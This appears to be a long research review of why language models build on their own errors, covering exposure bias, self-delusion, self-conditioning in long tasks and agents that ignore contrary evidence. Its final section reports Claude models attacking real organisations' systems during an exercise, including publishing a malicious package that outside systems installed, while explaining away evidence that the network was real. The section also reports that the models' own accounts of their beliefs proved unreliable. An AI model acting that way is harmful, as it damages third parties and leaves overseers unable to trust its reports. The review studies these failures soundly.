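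Finally, He and colleagues trained their models on text from the same source as the real prefixes. Arora and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-2 on the Wikipedia collection that supplied their prompts, so the model faced some distribution shift as well as its own mistakes. No one has run both measures on the same model at the same length, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. But the results are compatible, because the effect can be small for short, sampled text from a familiar source and much larger for long, greedy text from a less familiar one.

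### Exposure bias under domain shift

Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied exposure bias and distribution shift together in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English system on medical text, then tested it on more medical text and on four kinds of text not used in training: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human raters counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

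Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of the translations of medical text and 33% to 35% of the translations of unfamiliar text. For example, the system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable start, but the rest appears to come from warnings on medicines.

To see how much of this was due to exposure bias, the researchers gave some systems a second stage of training, called minimum risk training. The system produces several translations of each sentence, and training raises the probability of those closest to the reference, so the system is trained on prefixes it generated itself. The table shows the results for the better of their two baseline systems.

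| Training | BLEU on medical text | BLEU on unfamiliar text | Hallucinations on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| With minimum risk training | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Minimum risk training made no difference on familiar text, so a developer who tested only on such text would have seen no reason to use it. On unfamiliar text it removed only about a fifth of the hallucinations, which suggests that domain shift was the larger problem. Like the 2015 comparison, this one can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the reward, because minimum risk training also rewards a version of the BLEU score.

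In a second test, Wang and Sennrich paired unfamiliar source sentences with random sentences from the medical test set and measured the probability the system gave each word. After the first few words, it gave the words of a random medical sentence about the same probability as those of the correct translation. Once a translation had started wrongly, the source sentence therefore did little to correct it. On medical sources, the system strongly preferred the correct first words, so it rarely started wrongly. The system was familiar with medical text, which may have raised the random sentences' probabilities somewhat, but that would also help a hallucination continue.

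Domain shift and exposure bias act together. Domain shift makes a system more likely to start its output with an error, and a system that relies too much on its own previous words then continues from that error.

These hallucinations were also confident failures, because the system gave them high probabilities. A wider search for the most probable translation increased the share of hallucinations from 27%, when the system kept one candidate at a time, to 39%, when it kept 50. This suggests that too narrow a search did not cause them. With minimum risk training, the share rose less, from 24% to 32%.

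### What carries over to current models

All of these models were small by current standards, and most were trained only with teacher forcing. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, and current models write thousands of tokens where these wrote at most a few hundred. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how much exposure bias affects current models. The limits of perplexity still apply, because they follow from its definition.

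Teacher forcing remains common in distillation, where a small student model learns from text by a larger teacher, and the mismatch still appears there. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) tested a student that handles both images and text on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the student's total error on its own prefixes and on the true ones widened with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* reports accumulating errors in a student based on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the excess-error measure from 2022 with the teacher as the expert. This use is more natural because the student's goal is to match the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong.

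The mismatch also occurs in models that don't write from left to right. *MemDLM* (2026) studied a masked diffusion model, which starts from a blank response and fills in the words over several rounds. The researchers measured the model's loss on the remaining words both when it had filled in the earlier ones itself and when those were correct. The ratio of the first loss to the second rose steeply by the end of the process. As with the BLEU scores in translation, some of this increase may be harmless, since a good response in different words also makes the reference words less likely.

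Some recent work still bases stronger claims on theory. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* cites faster-than-linear growth in the error bound and warns of "total logical collapse" once a model drifts. The error measured in GPT-2, however, was far below the worst-case bound.

Exposure bias hardly matters in some current systems. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches long documents in several steps, each depending on the passages already found. For documents of the usual length, training on the true earlier passages worked about as well as training on the system's own noisy choices, and for longer documents it worked better. The paper's explanation is that training leaves a wide margin between the right passage and the wrong ones, so a small error in an earlier step rarely changes which passage comes first. The translation system had almost no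 such margin after its first few words.

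## Why do language models build on their own mistakes, and do current ones still?

Language models build on their own mistakes. Once a false statement or a wrong number appears in the text a model is continuing, the model often makes further errors or carries the wrong number forward. Larger models don't reliably avoid this. Reasoning before answering often helps, and the strongest reasoning models in a 2026 test lost only a few points when they saw a wrong attempt at a mathematics problem. Long conversations may still be a weakness, but the best evidence on them is from 2025.

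### Self-delusion

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes self-delusion, in which a model draws a conclusion about the world from an action that it took itself. In the paper's example, one closed box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and opens that box. A model then learns from recordings of many such rounds, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

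The recordings teach the model that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both are true of the expert. But when the model has to choose, nobody tells it where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the model opened. If the model treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = a | a) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

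The 1 is the probability that an expert would open box a if the prize were in it, and the 0 is the probability that an expert would open box a if the prize were in the other box. The model therefore predicts the prize with probability 1 whichever box it picked, but half the time the box contains a frog.

To avoid this, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention comes from outside the process that produced the recordings, so it carries no information about where the prize is. The probability of θ stays at ½, and

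P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The contents of the box the model opens still count as evidence. If it opens box 1 and sees a frog, it can infer that the prize is in box 2. In general, a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them.

The problem arises only because the expert had information that the model lacks. If the model could also hear where the prize was, both calculations would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If opening a box put the prize there, a prediction of 1 would be correct. A list of choices and outcomes doesn't show whether opening the box put the prize there or the expert chose the box because the prize was already in it.

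Self-delusion can happen to a model that fits its training data perfectly, so it isn't exposure bias in the strict sense. The argument from He and colleagues in the previous section still holds. If a perfect model wrote out both the choice and the outcome, its records would look just like the expert's, with a prize every time. Frogs appear only when a real box supplies the outcome. Exposure bias is a form of covariate shift, but the box example is a concept shift, because the input "opened box 1" is familiar and the correct probability of a prize after it has changed from 100% to 50%.

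As Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), more data of the same kind therefore can't help. They trained small models on simple games and found self-delusion there too. They also describe how it could affect a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and, being uncertain, guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the model's input, and in human text, someone who names the author has usually looked it up. Suppose the model gave "Maxwell" a 30% chance before writing the name, and people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. If the model treats the name as if a person had written it, it will continue as though "Maxwell" were about 95% likely to be right, although it has learned nothing new.

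### The expert-text hypothesis

A LessWrong post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, suggests that ordinary training encourages this mistake and that later training makes it worse. In its example, a physics professor writes that a certain method is the state of the art in an obscure field. Readers who have never heard of the method can still infer that it is probably the best one and that the professor will keep treating it that way. Language models constantly see texts like this in training, and they learn to treat each new statement as information about the world because doing so helps them predict the next words.

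When the model writes the text itself, anything in it that the model hadn't already learned is invented, so the text gives the model no new facts. But ordinary training doesn't teach the model to treat its own words differently from other people's.

Developers then tune the model to answer as an expert would. According to the post, this strengthens the effect, because a statement from an expert deserves more trust than one from a stranger. It would also explain why tuned models seldom correct themselves, since an expert would rarely need to write "I was wrong, the answer is actually Q".

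This is a hypothesis, and the post reports no experiment. It gives a second possible reason for the overconfidence. A person can write a good example answer knowing only what is true, but needs to know what the model knows to write a good example of "I don't know". In the comments, one reader asks whether the argument needs experts, since high-quality text of any kind rarely contains self-corrections. Another points to a published chain of thought from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in which the model began to state a fact it hadn't yet derived, stopped, and worked it out.

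GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning is consistent with the hypothesis, but the preferences of human raters could explain it equally well. A better test would be to insert the same false statement into the earlier output of both the untuned and tuned versions of a model, and compare how often each version corrects it.

### Snowballing hallucinations

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that models generate justifications for their own errors. The study asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no". The first word was often wrong because these questions take several steps to work out, and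 a model can't do all the steps while producing a single token.

The explanation then had to support the model's initial answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims.

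The percentages may be somewhat too high. The researchers checked only false claims, so the right reply was always "no", and a general tendency to say "no" would have looked like recognition. They also chose the questions to produce the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors. They made none on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could separately recognise as false. Reasoning before answering kept the model from committing to an answer in its first word, but an early mistake in the reasoning could still commit it to a wrong one.

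*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures something similar in answers that contain many factual claims. It compares the chance that a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one. The ratio of the first to the second rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of that came from topics a model knew nothing about, where every claim was likely to be wrong. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

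That is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody changed the earlier claim to see what happened to the next one. Two neighbouring claims could both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail. The ratio may also rise with model size partly because of how it is calculated. If a small model gets half its claims wrong even after a supported one, its ratio can't exceed 2, while a more accurate model's ratio can go higher.

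### Errors in the model's history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed the models' earlier output. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

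All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty came from combining these steps while keeping a running total.

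Accuracy fell from turn to turn. The growing context might have made the task harder whatever it contained, or the models' earlier mistakes might have caused new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' previous answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy did drop somewhat, but less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at the same turn fell further, even in these very large models. Context length can't explain this further drop, because it was the same in every case. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

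Turning on thinking eliminated the effect. Thinking models write out their reasoning before each answer, and in this test the reasoning from earlier turns was removed from the context. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models toward correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that each turn's reasoning started afresh. They also found that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

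Gemma 3 models without this training still made more errors after a faulty history, even when asked to think step by step. Asking models to recheck their previous total had mixed results because the checks used up context and sometimes contained mistakes.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. This remedy works well for keeping a running total, because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that has to remember an instruction from an hour ago could lose it. Deleting turns also shortens the context, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

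The running-total task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of failed agent runs. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the task failed. These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted the records, and an agent might also repeat a mistake because it still faces the same difficulty.

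### One wrong number

In one study of a simulated ledger, a single error persisted without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the model Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a count of the records so far, among other things. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

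From step 100 on, Serval changed one of the model's own lines so that the count was 10 too high. About 16 to 20 steps later, the model's count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In a second set of 20 runs, each later message began with a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

The model could evidently use the true count when it had one, but without it, its count depended on the number in its own previous line. The experiment doesn't establish why. The model might have treated that number as reliable, applied a rule of adding 1, or continued a visible pattern. The task also asked it to carry the count forward, so adding 1 to the last number was a fairly reasonable way to follow instructions.

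The reminders came from the experimenter's program, which always had the true count, and few real systems have such a source. One reminder may not be enough either. In a further test, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. With a true reminder every time there were none, but with neutral text of the same length there were errors in 19 runs. In another set of 15 runs, a single reminder after the first error led to a lasting recovery in four, a recovery followed by a relapse in four, and no recovery in five. (One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to tell.)

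These results all come from one compressed model, run without thinking, on one artificial task in French. The count was also much easier to keep than a running total, which is probably why this model counted for 400 steps without error when larger models lost track of a sum within 15 steps.

### Separating three explanations

A model might make errors after a history that contains mistakes for at least three reasons. The history may be unlike its training data, which is called exposure bias. The model may treat its own earlier statements as evidence, which is called self-delusion. Or it may continue the pattern in the text, adding more mistakes where there are already many. The running-total and ledger experiments test different parts of this account.

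| Explanation | Prediction after many wrong totals | Prediction after one count is 10 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar history | New errors | New errors |
| Trust in its own last number | Correct additions to a wrong total | Correct counting from the wrong number |
| Pattern continuation | New errors | Correct counting from the wrong number |
| **Result** | **New errors** | **Correct counting from the wrong number** |

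The second row depends on how Sinha and colleagues scored each turn. They counted an answer as correct if the change from the previous total was right, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that trusted its last total would have lost no accuracy, so that kind of self-delusion can't explain the drop. Unfamiliar text and pattern continuation could each explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

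An unfamiliar history isn't enough to explain the ledger result, because the model kept counting correctly. Self-delusion and pattern continuation remain possible explanations. Pattern continuation is the only explanation in the table that fits both results, but the two tasks differ enough that the results could have different causes.

A broader kind of self-delusion would be hard to tell apart from pattern continuation. Many wrong totals suggest a careless writer, who is likely to make more mistakes. That inference would be sound if a human had written the text, but a model that applied it to its own output would start making errors it could have avoided. The box example does isolate self-delusion, since the model there fits its data perfectly and has only one action to go on. It works because we know exactly what the expert knew, but nobody knows exactly what the people who wrote a language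 model's training text knew.

### Conversations that go wrong early

Users often explain what they want over several messages, and a model that answers too soon has to fill the gaps with assumptions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations covering six kinds of task, including programming, elementary mathematics and summarising documents. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

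When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Listing all the pieces in one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. In the two models tested for it, splitting the instruction over just two turns was enough to cause a drop.

The models' best results fell much less than their average. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th percentile score, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. The same model could therefore do well in one conversation and fail in the next with the same instruction. The researchers found that models tended to propose full answers early,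 by assuming details they hadn't yet been given, and then to rely too much on those answers.

For two models, they also tried repeating what the user had said. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
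| One piece per turn, then everything again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything in the first row's list, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score. The model's own premature answers are the obvious candidate, but the user's incomplete requests and the longer context could also have contributed, and this comparison doesn't separate the three. It also doesn't distinguish self-delusion from pattern continuation. A model that assumes a detail and later treats it as the user's requirement has drawn a false conclusion from its own words, much as in the box example, but a model that just edits its last draft would look the same.

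The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, whereas thinking had removed the effect in the running-total task. One possible reason is that each turn of the running-total task contains everything the model needs to take the next step, while a model with half an instruction has to either ask or guess. The reasoning models' replies were also about a third longer than the others', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

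The users were simulated. Real users might notice a wrong assumption and object, but they might also forget a requirement or change their minds, which the simulated users never did. Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem.

### Newer models

Wrong work in their context can still mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check each solution before solving the problem again. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the models over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

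| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two proprietary models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost about 2 to 3 points, while the open-weight models lost between 14 and 33. Good open-weight models solved these problems only some of the time, so a wrong attempt could easily change the result. The losses would probably be smaller on problems that a model finds easy. The proprietary models were close to their ceiling on some of these sets, which may have hidden part of the effect.

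A history of wrong totals had not hurt Qwen3's thinking models, but here Qwen3-32B lost about 16 points. A model can easily redo an addition from the numbers it has, but solving a hard problem requires an idea for how to approach it, and the wrong attempt supplies one. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' solutions were closer to the wrong attempt when the models had seen it than when they had not.

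Most of the wrong attempts came from other models, so the results don't show that a model's own mistakes affect it more than another model's. Cheng and colleagues also told the open-weight models that the attempts were wrong, and accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. The warning should have removed the effect if the models built on the attempts only because they treated them as good evidence, so this can't be the whole cause. The test doesn't distinguish between copying and unfamiliar text as other possible causes.

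When models did work from their own previous answers, the results depended on how strongly wrong attempts affected them. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its answer. Sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one improved its accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that errors in the context could mislead proprietary models, even on problems they otherwise answered confidently. A model's accuracy on a problem without errors in the context poorly predicted its accuracy with them.

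These studies don't repeat Laban's comparison. The closest test of newer models in conversation is *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 scored highest. In all five model families where thinking could be switched on and off, turning it on raised scores by 7 to 14 points. It helped least on tasks where the model had to hold back from acting, which suggests answering too soon is still a problem.

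In one kind of task, a model kept better track of the current state when it saw only the user's messages and not its own earlier replies. In another, its earlier replies helped it keep to minor requirements that were otherwise easy to miss. A developer who deletes old replies to get rid of mistakes may therefore also delete something the model was using correctly.

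## Why do agents ignore evidence that an assumption is wrong?

Agents often persist in a mistake even when their context contains evidence that would correct it. Some never mention the evidence. Others notice it but misread it, or change their plan without giving up the belief behind it. This probably happens partly because agents train in environments that rarely contradict their plans, are influenced by their own earlier actions, and lack an acceptable way to give up.

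### From evidence to a new plan

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

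To recover from an error like this, an agent has to receive the evidence in its context and notice it. It then has to read the evidence as bearing on the assumption that Alex has the message, and not only as a sign that Alex is busy. Finally, it has to change its plan and contact the real Alex. A failure at any of these four steps leaves the agent waiting, but the remedies differ. A clearer error message could help an agent that overlooks the evidence, but might do little for one that notices it and explains it away.

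### Evidence that agents have to look for

Sometimes an agent sees the evidence only if it looks for it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 256 artificial decision problems. In each one, the agent sees a series of cases described by numbers and picks one of four actions. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. A new factor replaces one that used to matter, and another factor reverses its effect. The agent can try out invented cases at any time, and it also sees the scores of its real decisions, so an outdated belief should show up as falling scores.

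On a scale where random choices average 0 and perfect ones get 100, the eight models averaged about 37. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67. Removing the rule change raised the average by only 6.2 points, so outdated beliefs account for a fairly small part of the shortfall. The models often hadn't learned the original rule well either. The standard test hides earlier cases and decisions. Leaving them in view raised the average by 9.4 points, so the models learned better when they were shown the evidence than when they had to collect it.

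Collecting more evidence didn't reliably help agents identify what had changed. On average, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 different cases per problem and Gemini tried 88, but Gemini scored 64 out of 100 and DeepSeek scored 45.

### Evidence that agents pass over

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted the complete solution to each task where agents would come across it, to test whether they notice useful information. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

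The researchers gave three models ten attempts at each task. They counted the solution as seen if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if the agent ran any command that referred to it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
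| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The agents are unlikely to have avoided the solution deliberately because it looked like a trap or like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The model found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the agent never mentioned it. The reasoning may not include every motive, but a second result also counts against deliberate avoidance. If gpt-oss-120b had been trying to avoid a trap, more reasoning should have made it better at doing so, but on Terminal-Bench it used 18% of the solutions it saw at low reasoning effort and 46% at high.

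This experiment is a better test of whether agents notice useful information than of whether they correct a wrong assumption. An agent that misses the planted solution can still do the task the ordinary way. The same agent might respond to an error message that stops it from continuing.

### Evidence that agents misread

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when something blocks their usual approach. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from a successful run and lists what the agent took for granted, such as being able to write to a certain folder. It then changes the environment to make one of these assumptions false, without changing the instructions or the conditions for passing. The researchers kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed on it, a revised solution worked,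 and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

For example, one task required the agent to start a server in the background, and successful runs had used a standard command called nohup. In the changed version, nohup failed with the message "Operation not permitted", although starting the server without it still worked. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server directly. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and failed.

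Seven models made five attempts at each of 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. Their average success rate was lower on the changed tasks, falling from 84% to 53% on the first of three task sets, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks (94.5% vs. 89.4%) but worse on the changed ones (61.9% vs. 74.2%).

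To find out where the agents failed, Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step of the runs on the first set of changed tasks. The table compares two models.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Found a way around it | 77.5% | 47.1% |
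| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected the changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much worse at interpreting them. It also repeated a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 sometimes misread evidence too. One task was to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as "ERROR", but the researchers had stored the files in a text encoding that made a simple search return zero without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zeros looked suspicious, repeated the search, and concluded that the words weren't there. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model on most of these tests, inspected a file's bytes in one run and got the right counts.

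The judge had access to each run's pass or fail result, which may have affected its labels. The label "Found a way around it" also requires the new approach to work, so its close link with completing the task is partly true by definition. It is more useful to compare only the runs in which Grok-4.20 found a way around the obstacle. In those runs, it completed 64% of the tasks when it had identified the cause and 20% when it hadn't. This gap doesn't prove that a correct diagnosis helped, because changes that are easy to identify may also be easy to work around.

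The researchers also tried describing the change in the instructions, without saying how to deal with it. They measured the share of the lost performance that this recovered:

recovered share = (P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

where each P is a success rate. The average was 72%. It would be wrong to conclude that 72% of the problem is a failure to notice. An agent that knows about the change from the start never forms the wrong plan, so it doesn't have to notice, diagnose or revise anything. The other 28% presumably reflects tasks that the change made harder even for an agent that knew about it.

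### Plans that change while the belief stays

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues also traced errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. In one such run, an agent that was checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. (The remaining run is presumably one in which no agent saw it.)

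In 34 runs, agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents ended up in the same loop in a different form.

The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain an error and some evidence against it. Agents act on the evidence in 900 runs, and 890 of those succeed. The other 100 runs, in which agents ignore the evidence, all fail. Agents therefore acted on the evidence in 10 of the 110 failures, or 9%. The study found a similar share, 7 of 68, or 10%. Its result is compatible with agents that nearly always respond to evidence and with agents that rarely do.

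The 95 runs weren't a random sample of failures, although most were similar in length to the other runs in the collection they came from. A language model annotated them, and nobody has measured how well its annotations agree with those of human readers. Hindsight may also have influenced the annotations, since contradictions are easier to spot in a complete record than in the middle of a task.

The AGNI results, which include successes as well as failures, are more encouraging. Agents still succeeded on an average of 53% of changed tasks, down from 84%, which means they often correct a wrong assumption, at least when it interferes with the task. The changed tasks don't represent the changes an agent would meet in ordinary use, so 53% isn't a general rate of correction.

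*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) tested agents on 227 tasks in which something changes midway, such as ticket prices changing while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. Some agents kept acting on outdated information, some misdiagnosed what had changed, and some adopted a new plan but didn't check that it had worked. An agent that skips this check can change its plan and still fail without knowing it. The 35% doesn't measure how often agents corrected a wrong assumption, because the tasks were also difficult in other ways, and some were impossible, so the right response was to say so.

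### A real network that models treated as a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. On July 30, Anthropic explained that the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now blames *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when that could cause harm.

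The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had plenty of evidence that the network was real. When researchers showed separate copies of it each tool output from the run, one at a time, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%. At one point the model wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", then concluded in the next step that the network was probably simulated.

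The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, and the copies didn't have the earlier context, which included an instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was a good reason to expect a simulation at first, but it became a much weaker one as evidence against it accumulated over hundreds of actions.

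To test whether the model's stated belief was driving its behaviour, Anthropic reran it from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it had just seen. In reruns starting shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, it said the network might be real about 88% of the time when the signs of a real network were clearer, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. If a false belief had been the only reason for its actions, weakening that belief should have made them less common.

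The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers reran the task with an added line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

These results count against a pure false-belief explanation, but less strongly than the jump from 11% to 88% suggests. A model can acknowledge that a network might be real while considering it very unlikely. When the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the clearer evidence raised the share of answers acknowledging this possibility only from 10% to 17%, a difference within the margin of error. In one follow-up exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing.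 The clearer evidence may have made the model more willing to mention its doubts without changing its belief that it was in a simulation.

Even so, a careful agent would stop before it was certain. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, then at a 5% chance that the company is real, the expected harm of continuing is five times the harm of failing the exercise. The model's belief did affect its actions, since it stopped its original plan because of the unambiguous statement. But given the possible harm, it should have stopped on far less evidence.

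Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. The model took some action against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the extra evidence. Evidence that contradicted the model's assumption worked much better. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition cut it to zero.

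Anthropic carried out this assessment itself and used language models to classify much of the material. The main findings come from a handful of runs. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR will have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Three explanations

One explanation, suggested by Engländer and colleagues, is that in most training runs the results of an agent's actions fit its plan, so it learns to fetch the information it expects and pays little attention to anything else. They compared a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks with one fine-tuned on a broader range of command-line tasks. The AppWorld model solved more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

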